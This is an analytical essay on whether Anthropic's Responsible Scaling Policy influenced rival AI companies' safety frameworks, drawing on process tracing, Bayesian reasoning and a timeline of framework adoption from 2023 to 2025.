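# Did Voluntary Frontier Safety Frameworks Change How Rival AI Companies Behave?

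## What frontier safety frameworks are and what influence is claimed for them

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which dangerous abilities it will look for in its most capable models and what protections it will put in place if it finds them. The frameworks deal with severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack well-defended computer systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. It covered only disasters that an AI model directly causes, that would not have happened without the model, and that are on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023).

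By December 2025, eleven more companies had followed with their own policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the nonprofit evaluator that first proposed such policies. Anthropic says that its policy encouraged rivals to write theirs, and that the principles behind these documents later informed laws. If that is right, one company can raise safety standards across a competitive industry by publishing safety commitments and keeping them.

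### From threshold to safeguard

The core of a framework is the if-then commitment that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place. In the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect in May 2025, one such condition is a capability threshold called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses this threshold when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

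Anthropic tested for the threshold in two stages. It first checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. That meant either a jump in test performance equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency), or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. A model that met neither condition needed no further tests unless the executive in charge of the policy ordered them.

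The full assessment required staff to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, barring surprising advances in techniques for improving a model after its initial training. If they could not show this, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, even if no one had demonstrated that it had.

The "then" was a set of safeguards called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. They had to withstand persistent attempts to get dangerous help out of the model. They also had to make it very hard for criminals and other non-state attackers to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic would release the model only after it had assessed whether the safeguards met the standard and tested the model again to make sure it did not need the next level up.

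Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months after the activation. Because the burden of proof was on showing that the risk was low, doubt alone was enough to trigger the "then" part of the if-then commitment.

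A full framework adds supporting parts to commitments like this one. METR lists nine common elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests of a model's full capabilities, a schedule for those tests, accountability arrangements, and a procedure for updating the policy. All twelve policies in METR's comparison contain deployment safeguards, but only eight contain conditions for halting development.

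### Three frameworks and the sense in which they are voluntary

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) uses AI Safety Levels, which the company modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic (2023) originally put a chess program at level 1 and its own models at level 2, and left level 4 and above to be defined later. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, drops the old commitment to pause, and requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models. Version 3.4, from July 2026, is the latest on the policy page that Anthropic (2026) updated in December.

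Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. In September 2026, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical, for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, it had disclosed that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

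Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) around "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a given route. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and risks from AI that does AI research or pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It also considers marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what rival models already create. If equally capable models are publicly available with few protections, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little danger.

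No law required any of these documents when the companies first wrote them. The company that makes the promise also runs the tests, interprets the results, and can change the promise. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. Anthropic gave its board the final say over changes to the RSP, after consultation with a separate trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, described the RSP as something the company was "unilaterally adopting" and, in the same passage, as a commitment to pause. Some critics think the two descriptions conflict. One, commenting under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the web forum LessWrong, argued that anyone who "can simply change the commitment any time" has not committed to pausing.

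The word "voluntary" has since become less accurate. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks, and California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to the new laws with separate compliance documents. When OpenAI (2026) published its compliance document, it said that its Preparedness Framework still contains practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The voluntary part is now largely how far a company goes beyond the legal minimum.

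### What Anthropic hoped for and how it graded itself

From the start, Anthropic intended the RSP to have effects outside the company. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) described four ways it had hoped the policy would work and assessed how they had turned out after two and a half years.

Anthropic wanted the RSP to work partly as an internal "forcing function", making safeguards a condition of launching a model so that a large and growing organisation would treat them as urgent. The company considers this a success. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, separate programs that screen what users type and what the model answers, and it found the whole standard feasible at reasonable cost.

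Karnofsky agrees about the classifiers and explains why a written policy mattered. Making a model hard to trick takes work from many teams with different managers and priorities. They have to build the classifiers into the product, deal with customers whose harmless requests get blocked, decide who deserves an exemption, and get partner companies to run the same protections. A public goal gave them all a reason to cooperate, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. On security, he says the drive to protect model weights led to limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, but may have drawn attention away from more ordinary security work. He thinks the higher levels did harm because the company saw no way to meet them in time without something like a pause, so staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models were not yet dangerous enough to trigger them.

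Anthropic hoped to influence rivals through a "race to the top", in which announcing the RSP would encourage other companies to introduce similar policies. Those policies might in time become industry standards or inform laws. Anthropic judges that this worked. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind each adopted a "broadly similar" framework within "a few months" of the announcement. It also says that some companies have deployed classifiers against bioweapons "in a similar vein" to its own, and that the principles behind the voluntary standards helped to inform laws in California, New York and the European Union.

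Those sentences make a causal claim, which Anthropic supports mostly with the order of events. OpenAI's framework appeared about three months after the RSP and Google DeepMind's about eight, so "a few months" fits OpenAI better than Google DeepMind. The announcement doesn't quote either rival saying that the RSP prompted it to act. Outside observers give the claim some support. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a March 2026 analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP.

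When Anthropic first used the phrase in 2023, it hoped that if frontier companies adopted the RSP as a standard, competition between them would go into "solving safety problems". A list of companies with frameworks therefore establishes only adoption, which was the precondition for better safety. In the 2026 verdict, only the remark about classifiers concerns what rivals did to protect their models.

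Anthropic had also expected its thresholds to create more agreement about risk. When a model crossed one, the company would apply the safeguards itself and then use its evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. Anthropic reports that this did not happen, "although there was some of this effect". The thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had anticipated, and a company has little evidence to persuade others with when it is unsure whether its own model is dangerous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Karnofsky is somewhat more generous and credits the frameworks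 with more published risk assessment and with safeguards that grew as test scores rose.

Anthropic knew in 2023 that it probably could not meet the most demanding safeguards alone, such as protection against misuse by a state's own specialists. It expected that by the time models needed such safeguards, the world would see the danger and governments would help coordinate a response. That has not happened either. Anthropic says that governments have acted slowly, that policy has turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety discussions have gained little traction at the US federal level. It also cites a report in which the research institute RAND judged security against the most capable state attackers to be "currently not possible". Anthropic therefore moved the measures it could not promise alone into the recommendations for the whole industry. It has not given up on governments.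 In November 2026 its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation.

Anthropic is judging its own success here, in an announcement that had to justify a new policy. The successes it lists support the parts of the old policy that it kept, and the failures support the parts that it relaxed. Because admitting these failures helped Anthropic make its case, there is less reason to trust the admissions than when an admission only hurts the company. They also place most of the blame on an immature science of testing and on slow governments. Karnofsky is more candid about design mistakes, including his own, but he works for Anthropic and had pushed for the change for about a year. Williams and Freund warn that under the new reporting system Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework", and the same caution applies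 to its account of its influence.

### Other readings of the same events

Companies may instead have adopted frameworks in response to governments rather than to each other, in which case the adoptions share a common cause. Google DeepMind, for example, presented the February 2025 update to its framework as a contribution to the effort that the Seoul commitments began (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Rivals may also have copied the framework document without changing their behavior. Karnofsky himself allows for this. If a company made its commitment only to look good, he expects the commitment to have little or no effect and the company to abandon it once it becomes burdensome.

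The frameworks may instead have encouraged rivals to loosen their commitments. OpenAI's 2025 revision lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

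Finally, the frameworks may have displaced stronger rules. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that most of the AI safety community's talent and money went into evaluations and company commitments, when they should have gone into persuading governments to directly limit how much computing power developers could use.

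## Separating influence from other explanations

The claim that the RSP changed rivals' behavior is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which rival, which behavior, or what the rival would have done otherwise. A testable version would specify all three, for example that OpenAI took a particular action because Anthropic published the RSP in September 2023, and would otherwise have taken it later, less thoroughly, or not at all. If the RSP only brought a rival's plans forward by a year, it still had an effect, though a smaller one than if it had caused those plans.

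### Four outcomes that need separate evidence

If a rival publishes a framework, the best evidence that Anthropic's RSP caused it would be a record of the decision, such as a memo or a participant's account, showing that the company started work because Anthropic already had a policy. Proof that the rival was drafting before the RSP was published in September 2023 would count against this explanation. A publication date just before a government deadline would also count against it, but more weakly.

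A rival's framework may resemble Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy without having been influenced by it. A company writing about severe risks on its own would probably also include common elements such as protecting model weights. Stronger evidence of influence would be a shared distinctive feature, such as an unusual threshold, a number with no obvious rationale, or a mistake. Even that would not be good evidence if the feature also appeared in an earlier document that both companies had read.

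A rival can publish a new framework without changing its testing or safeguards, since the framework may only describe what the company was already doing. Evidence of influence on those practices would be tests or safeguards that the rival did not have before, had not already planned, and built along the lines Anthropic had published.

Finally, a rival may give up something commercially valuable, for example by delaying a finished model, withholding a feature, or turning away paying customers. This is the hardest outcome to fake because it costs money. But companies also delay models that are faulty or too expensive to run, so a delay suggests influence only if a safety commitment caused it. A lack of delays is evidence against influence only if one of the company's models reached a threshold that called for a delay.

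One of these outcomes can occur without the others. Van Evera (1997), in *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories*, a chapter of a methods guide for political scientists, points out that a theory with three causal links contains six testable claims, because each step may affect every later one. Suppose the theory is that the RSP led a rival to publish a framework, the framework led to better safeguards, and the safeguards delayed a product. Any one of those claims could be false while the others were true. The RSP could also have improved the rival's safeguards without the rival's framework playing any part. Once Anthropic had shown that its classifiers were effective and practical, engineers at other companies had a reason to build similar ones, whatever their employer's policy required.

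Influence towards weaker commitments needs the same treatment. A rival can copy an escape clause tied to competitors' behavior, like the one in OpenAI's 2025 revision, as easily as a threshold. Whether the rival then uses the clause is a separate question about its conduct.

### Six explanations for the same behavior

When a rival does any of these things after September 2023, there are at least six possible explanations. They lead to different expectations about when companies act, what they write and what they do.

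| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the RSP | Work starts after September 2023, sooner at companies that watch Anthropic closely | Repeats distinctive features of the RSP, including odd ones | Safeguards resemble Anthropic's, often after Anthropic has shown that they work |
| Government pressure | Several companies publish just before a summit or deadline | Follows the headings of the government's request | Strongest where officials check |
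| A shared adviser | Work follows the adviser's proposals or meetings | Matches the adviser's text, including parts missing from the RSP | Similar test methods, perhaps the same outside testers |
| A shared shock | Companies act at about the same time without contact | Same dangers, different structures | Concentrates on the danger that the shock revealed |
| Expected law | Activity rises as bills advance | Borrows legal terms and definitions | Record-keeping and disclosure come first |
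| The company's own prior plans | Work starts before September 2023 | Continues the company's earlier vocabulary | Extends existing teams and tests |

A shared shock, such as the release of a startlingly capable model, would worry every developer at once. Government pressure could also explain the earliest frameworks, because the British government was already asking companies about their safety policies in 2023.

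The shared adviser is METR. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that METR helped Anthropic develop the RSP and published a broader proposal of its own later the same month. A rival could therefore have taken the if-then structure from METR and paid little attention to Anthropic. But the two influences are hard to separate completely, because METR's proposal may have persuaded more people once a leading company had adopted something like it, in which case Anthropic was partly responsible for METR's influence.

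In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike, a process they called isomorphism. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organisations on which a company depends. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who cannot tell what works copy an organisation that looks successful or respectable. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same methods and carry them from one employer to the next. In these terms, imitating the RSP is mimetic, government pressure and expected law are coercive, and a shared adviser is mostly normative. The theory does not cover a shared shock or a company's prior plans.

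*The Iron Cage Revisited* (Powell, 2023), a lecture looking back at the original paper, states the conditions under which the theory applies. Fierce competition that selects for performance can make organisations similar by itself. Without such selection, the three pressures can make them similar in a well-structured field. AI companies compete fiercely over their models, but their customers cannot tell which safety framework works best. Powell expects mimicry where success is ambiguous or unpredictable. Safeguards against rare disasters fit that condition because a company cannot observe a disaster it prevented.

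The theory makes imitation of the RSP plausible, but it also makes the alternatives plausible, because the companies deal with the same governments and the same small group of evaluators. Powell also said he would now add other mechanisms, including proselytising and convening. Anthropic's promotion of a "race to the top" is an example of proselytising, and government summits are an example of convening.

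It is also easy to reverse cause and effect when applying the theory. Boxenbaum notes in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that many researchers came to assume similarity causes practices to spread, although the original theory treated similarity as a possible result. The similarity between frameworks therefore needs explaining, and any of the six explanations could account for some of it.

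### What different kinds of evidence can show

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single events, for which they have no large sample to compare. They look for evidence that one explanation would leave and others would not. Van Evera judges this evidence by how certain and how unique the prediction behind it is. A prediction is certain if the explanation could hardly be true if the prediction failed, and unique if no other known explanation makes the same prediction. Combining the two qualities gives four kinds of test.

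A hoop test uses a prediction that is certain but not unique. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. If not, the accused is innocent, but being in the state proves very little. For frameworks, the equivalent is whether the rival's staff knew about the RSP before they settled the part of their policy that it supposedly influenced. Anthropic's argument from the order of events passes this test, but so would any other explanation that allows the rival to publish second.

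Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a hypothesis, but failing one barely weakens it. A suspect holding a smoking gun moments after a shooting is very probably guilty, but most guilty people are never seen in that position. An internal message at a rival company telling staff to write a version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would be similarly strong evidence of influence. Failing to find one would mean little, since outsiders rarely see such messages.

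Van Evera calls a test doubly decisive when a hypothesis makes a prediction that is certain and that no other explanation makes, as with a security camera that records bank robbers' faces. A rival's full drafting history, with the reasons for each provision, would come close to such a test. Most evidence is much weaker, and he calls it a "straw in the wind". Prompt publication and a general similarity between two documents are both evidence of this weaker kind.

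People who accept this scheme can still disagree about which test applies to a fact. Van Evera describes a dispute over whether American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War of 1898 to seize the Philippines. No diary or official archive mentions such a plot. Some historians think this rules it out, while others reply that good conspirators leave no records. The same problem arises if OpenAI and Google DeepMind never credit the RSP in public. Companies have little reason to credit a competitor, so their silence is only straw-in-the-wind evidence against the RSP's influence.

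A test is also weaker when the facts are uncertain. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, observes that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests when the facts are in considerable doubt. For instance, if nobody outside a company knows when drafting began, the hoop test cannot rule anything out. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, warns against applying the categories rigidly, because the same fact can serve as a different test depending on how the researcher words the hypothesis and what is already known.

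### A worked example with illustrative numbers

The four categories give only a rough idea of how far a fact should change anyone's mind. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this explicit. In its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if explanation A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if explanation B is true)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio far from 1 changes them a lot.

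The rule works best for comparing two specific explanations. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, advise against comparing a hypothesis with the bare claim that it is false, because it can be false in countless ways. Their example is a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence of the suspect's guilt if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it.

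Explanation A is that a rival wrote its framework because of the RSP and modelled it on the RSP. Explanation B is that the rival was responding to a government request and would have written much the same document without the RSP. The comparison starts at even odds, which Fairfield and Charman recommend as one way to avoid favouring either side. All the probabilities below are illustrative.

Suppose the rival published within a few months of the RSP. If A is true, the chance of this might be 0.6, since a company that wants to catch up will move fast. If B is true, the chance might be 0.5, because the government was asking at about the same time. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2. Even odds therefore become 1.2 to 1, which raises the probability of A from 50% to about 55%.

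Suppose the rival's framework contains a distinctive provision that appears in the RSP and in no government text. Even if A is true, the chance of this might be only 0.3, because a company that borrows an idea often rewrites it beyond recognition. If B is true, the match would have to be a coincidence or come from some other source, so the chance might be 0.05. The ratio of these chances is 6, and multiplying 1.2 by 6 gives odds of 7.2 to 1, or a probability of about 88%.

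If a search finds no such provision, the ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74. The odds of A, which were 1.2 after the quick publication, then fall to about 0.9, a probability of 47%. Finding the provision would therefore change the probability of A far more than failing to find it.

Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, uses similar figures to illustrate a smoking gun. His evidence has a probability of 0.20 if the explanation is true and 0.05 if it is false, which raises an initial confidence of 40% to 73%. Fairfield and Charman think a ratio of 4 is too weak to count as a smoking gun. They measure evidence in decibels, where each tenfold increase in the ratio adds 10, and suggest about 30 decibels, or a ratio of 1,000, for decisive evidence. The copied provision comes to about 8 decibels. The quick publication comes to less than 1 decibel, and they cite a view that people cannot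 reliably judge differences that small. On this scale, the 88% is a fairly strong suspicion that still needs support.

This result also depends on leaving out METR. A third explanation is that both companies took the provision from METR's advice. If the chance of a match under that explanation is 0.25, and the three explanations start out equally likely, the matching provision alone leaves imitation of the RSP at 50%, METR's advice at 42% and government pressure at 8%. The match is good evidence against government pressure but hardly separates Anthropic's influence from METR's. To separate those two, someone would have to compare the provision's text with METR's own proposal.

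More than one explanation can also be true at once. Bennett gives the example of a sneeze, which may come from allergies, a cold, bright light, or all three. Similarly, a government request might lead a company to write a framework, and the RSP might then shape what it wrote. Fairfield and Charman would split the possibilities into graded alternatives, such as "mostly the RSP", "both about equally" and "mostly the government". This makes the claims more exact, though it can be hard to define where "mostly" begins.

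### Counting the same evidence twice

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if each probability is conditional on the evidence already counted. Suppose a researcher finds a second distinctive provision that matches, next to the first. If the government explanation is right despite the first match, both companies most likely drew on a source that the researcher missed, and they would probably have taken the neighbouring provision from it too. If the chance of the second match is therefore 0.9 under A and 0.8 under B, its ratio is only about 1.1, and multiplying that by the first match's ratio of 6 gives less than 7. Treating the second match as independent evidence would give it a ratio of 6 as well, for a combined ratio of 36.

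Repeated testimony causes the same problem. If five news articles say that rivals followed Anthropic and all five rely on Anthropic's announcement, they count as one piece of evidence. Bennett's rule is that evidence wholly determined by other evidence adds nothing. Even weak evidence adds up when it is independent. Ten such observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would together move the odds about as much as the copied provision.

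Fairfield and Charman admit that assigning these numbers involves a good deal of arbitrary choice. They think the method is more useful for finding out where people disagree. For example, a critic might think that a rival responding to government would have had a 0.2 chance of including the distinctive provision, instead of 0.05. The ratio would then fall from 6 to 1.5, and the disagreement would be about how common the provision was in 2023, which documents from the time could help to settle.

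### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to assume that an earlier framework led to a later one. Both may have a common cause, as in Van Evera's example of mittens and snow blowers, whose sales rise and fall together in the northern United States because of winter. Delay makes influence harder to infer because it gives other causes time to act. More than half of the frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts were announced in 2025, over a year after the RSP.

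Researchers also treat published documents as evidence of how companies behave. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly to gain legitimacy, and that these structures can become detached from the work people do. A safety framework could be an effective way to gain legitimacy. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research showing that AI companies kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently and did worst on securing model weights, which is one of the main commitments in safety frameworks.

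Researchers can score conduct directly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) checked companies' behavior against each of their promises. Scale AI, which tests other developers' models, did not get the point for reporting safety evaluations because the researchers found none for its own Donovan product. Stability AI missed the same point because the researchers found no relevant evidence. Scoring conduct is a better measure than counting policies, but it depends on what researchers can find, so a company that tests its models in secret gets the same score as one that does not test them.

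Another error is to accept testimony at face value when the source has a stake in the answer. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the evidence as "this source said this", and then asking how likely the source would be to say it under each explanation. Anthropic would probably say that its policy encouraged rivals if that were true. It might well say the same if governments had been the main influence, because it benefits from the credit and may sincerely believe the claim. If those chances were, for illustration, 0.9 and 0.7, the statement would be only about 1.3 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. A rival's admission that it had copied Anthropic would be stronger evidence, since the rival would have little reason to invent it.

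Studies of the companies with frameworks often ignore the companies without them, and a list of adopters cannot show what distinguishes them from everyone else. If companies that knew about the RSP but faced no government pressure mostly published no framework, that would suggest that Anthropic's example was not enough on its own. If several of them published one anyway, government pressure would look less important. Van Evera warns against "arguing by example" because examples count as evidence only if they roughly represent the full set of cases or are detailed enough to stand as case studies.

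## Who published a framework, when, and under what pressure

Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks between September 2023 and March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before they promised any government they would. Seven of the other nine published in early 2025, around a deadline they had agreed with governments.

| Date | Event | Outside pressure at the time |
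|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House | The US government announces the commitments |
| September 2023 | Britain asks leading companies for their safety policies | Britain will host a summit on 1–2 November |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the RSP | METR has advised Anthropic |
| 26 September 2023 | METR publishes its general proposal | METR is talking to companies and officials |
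| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI replies to Britain and describes its new Preparedness team | The summit is six days away |
| 27 October 2023 | Britain publishes the companies' replies and its "Emerging processes" paper | The summit is five days away |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the Preparedness Framework in beta | No public deadline |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes the FSF | The Seoul summit opens four days later |
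| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | They must publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris |
| Mid-2024 | Naver and Magic publish | The Paris deadline is months away |
| January–March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI publish | The Paris summit takes place on 10–11 February |

The White House commitments came first, but they lacked the if-then structure. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists six practices that many leading companies had agreed to that July: testing their models, sharing information, protecting model weights, taking reports of vulnerabilities, labelling AI-generated material and prioritising research on risks. It lists "responsible capability scaling", its term for setting danger thresholds and matching safeguards in advance, separately from these six. The July commitments can therefore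 explain why companies were testing for severe risks in 2023, but they do less to explain why companies began to write down in advance how they would respond to a bad result.

Companies still linked their frameworks to the July commitments. Anthropic said that the safeguards it already applied to its models overlapped significantly with what it had promised the White House. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, told a US Senate forum that OpenAI's safety work was another way of meeting those commitments. Twelve days later, OpenAI published the framework he had described.

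### METR's part in the origin

METR published its general proposal a week after the RSP, but the RSP drew on the METR team's earlier work. When Anthropic announced the RSP, it credited ARC Evals, the team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that later became METR, with originating a broader framework for such policies, and said that this work had inspired its own approach. The acknowledgement is good evidence of the team's influence because Anthropic could have claimed the idea for itself and had little reason to give the credit away.

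METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, with much of the intellectual content and thanks Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky also helped pitch the idea that year, before he worked on Anthropic's version of it. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full time in January 2025.

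The proposal already covered most of the nine elements that METR later found across the frameworks, including a readiness to pause. METR thought it realistic that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published its beta framework twelve weeks later. Anthropic had hoped for much the same thing, so OpenAI's decision doesn't show whose encouragement mattered.

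METR also had some contact with all three early adopters. OpenAI (2023) told the British government that, before GPT-4's release in March 2023, ARC tested whether early versions of the model could copy themselves and gather resources. Google DeepMind thanked METR in its first framework for its expertise on responsible capability scaling. The documented contact with OpenAI concerned testing a model, not advising on a policy, so the case for METR as a common cause is strongest for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

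METR still advises the industry. On the page for *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it links to example frameworks it has drafted and offers to help developers considering one. A company that started writing a framework in late 2024 could work from METR's material, three finished frameworks from leading developers, or both.

### Britain's request

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. The first of the nine areas on the UK Government's list is responsible capability scaling. According to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a company following this practice would state in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify if it found them, and what level of dangerous capability would make it slow down or pause.

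This is close to what METR was proposing, and the British government presented it to every leading developer at once. But the pressure was mild. Officials called their paper a "potential menu" and said they were not mandating any particular combination of practices.

The British government's request was probably not independent of METR and Anthropic. METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties about responsible scaling, and pointed readers to statements by Anthropic, a California state senator and Donelan. British officials said that their list came from companies, researchers and civil society, and that several companies were already practising capability scaling. If METR persuaded both Anthropic and the British government, the RSP and the request had a common cause, and one need not have led to the other.

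Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) dates Donelan's request only to September, which leaves open whether she wrote before or after Anthropic published its RSP on the 19th. If she wrote before, she was not reacting to the published RSP, although Anthropic or METR might have described it to her officials. If she wrote after, the RSP could have been her model. TechInformed reported that she also invited developers to present their plans for responsible capability scaling in a speech before the summit, so companies heard the request in public as well as in private.

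### What OpenAI already had under way

OpenAI already had a safety review process triggered by a model's capabilities before Anthropic published a framework. Microsoft told the British government that in 2021 it and OpenAI had established the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that met them needed a review before its first release. GPT-4 was the first model to meet them.

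OpenAI said that this board had some of the features discussed in connection with responsible scaling policies, and that lessons from the GPT-4 review would shape its new framework. But the board ruled only on releases, not on earlier questions such as whether to train a model of a certain size. Under the beta framework of December 2023, according to METR, OpenAI would release a model only if the risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing one only if the risk was "high" or lower. OpenAI's earlier practice could have led to the limit on releases, but the limit on development was new.

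OpenAI had announced the Preparedness team in October as part of its contributions to the British summit. Mądry would lead the team, which would study risks from persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN threats and autonomous replication. It would also write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" covering tests, protective actions and oversight. The announcement came about five weeks after the RSP. Choosing a leader and a research programme usually takes longer than that, so OpenAI had probably started some of the planning earlier. The White House commitments of July are one plausible reason.

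The clearest sign that OpenAI knew about the RSP is a note in its reply to the British government. OpenAI explained that it was avoiding the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model's abilities can rise sharply without a large increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. Anthropic and METR used that name, while the British government used "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI's staff therefore knew about these policies and expected readers to compare their own with them. Influence from either Anthropic or METR passes the hoop test, which requires that OpenAI knew about their policies, but the note does not distinguish one's influence from the other's.

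The date of the note is less certain than the date on the reply. An archived copy dated 26 October uses the name "Preparedness Framework" for OpenAI's policy, but Microsoft's reply from the same month used the older name, "Risk-Informed Development Policy", when referring readers to OpenAI's answer. OpenAI therefore appears to have edited its reply after choosing the new name, and may have changed the note at the same time.

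### What Google DeepMind already had under way

Google had published AI principles in 2018, and an internal council of senior leaders at Google DeepMind had been reviewing projects for more than five years. The council worked case by case, without public thresholds, and could recommend whether to continue with a model and on what conditions.

Some work on severe risks also seems to predate the RSP. Google DeepMind published the post *An early warning system for novel AI risks* in May 2023, and later linked to it in the testing section of its 2024 framework. When it replied to Britain in October 2023, the company was developing tests for biosecurity, persuasion, cybersecurity and autonomous replication.

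Google DeepMind also told the British government that a cross-department team was exploring safety frameworks for future models. One option was a spectrum of risk categories, each with recommended safeguards. Before training, staff would assign a model to a category by comparing its expected performance with that of similar models. During training, they would check that its performance was not greatly exceeding the forecast. After training, an expert committee could reassign the model if the evidence justified it.

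Google DeepMind had a plan this detailed 38 days after the RSP, which suggests that it had either been working on the problem already or moved very quickly once it saw what Anthropic and METR had published. The reply does not give a starting date for the team, so either is possible.

When the FSF appeared seven months later, Google DeepMind wrote that the wider discussion of "Responsible Capability Scaling" had informed it. A footnote cited the British paper, METR's proposal, the RSP and OpenAI's Preparedness work. This is the best public evidence that a rival drew on Anthropic's policy. But it is also evidence that Google DeepMind drew on the other three sources, and "Responsible Capability Scaling" was the British government's term.

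The team had been working on the project since at least the previous October, so it did not start because of the Seoul summit, though the summit may explain why the company published the week it did.

### From three frameworks to twelve

Sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies under the Seoul commitments, and four more signed later. METR noted in August 2024 that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before the summit. The commitments required little that was new from these three, and OpenAI described the information-sharing they called for as "aligning with steps we have already taken".

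The other seventeen signatories started without a framework. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, an American startup that builds coding models, published theirs in mid-2024. No others followed that year, but seven companies published theirs in the first three months of 2025.

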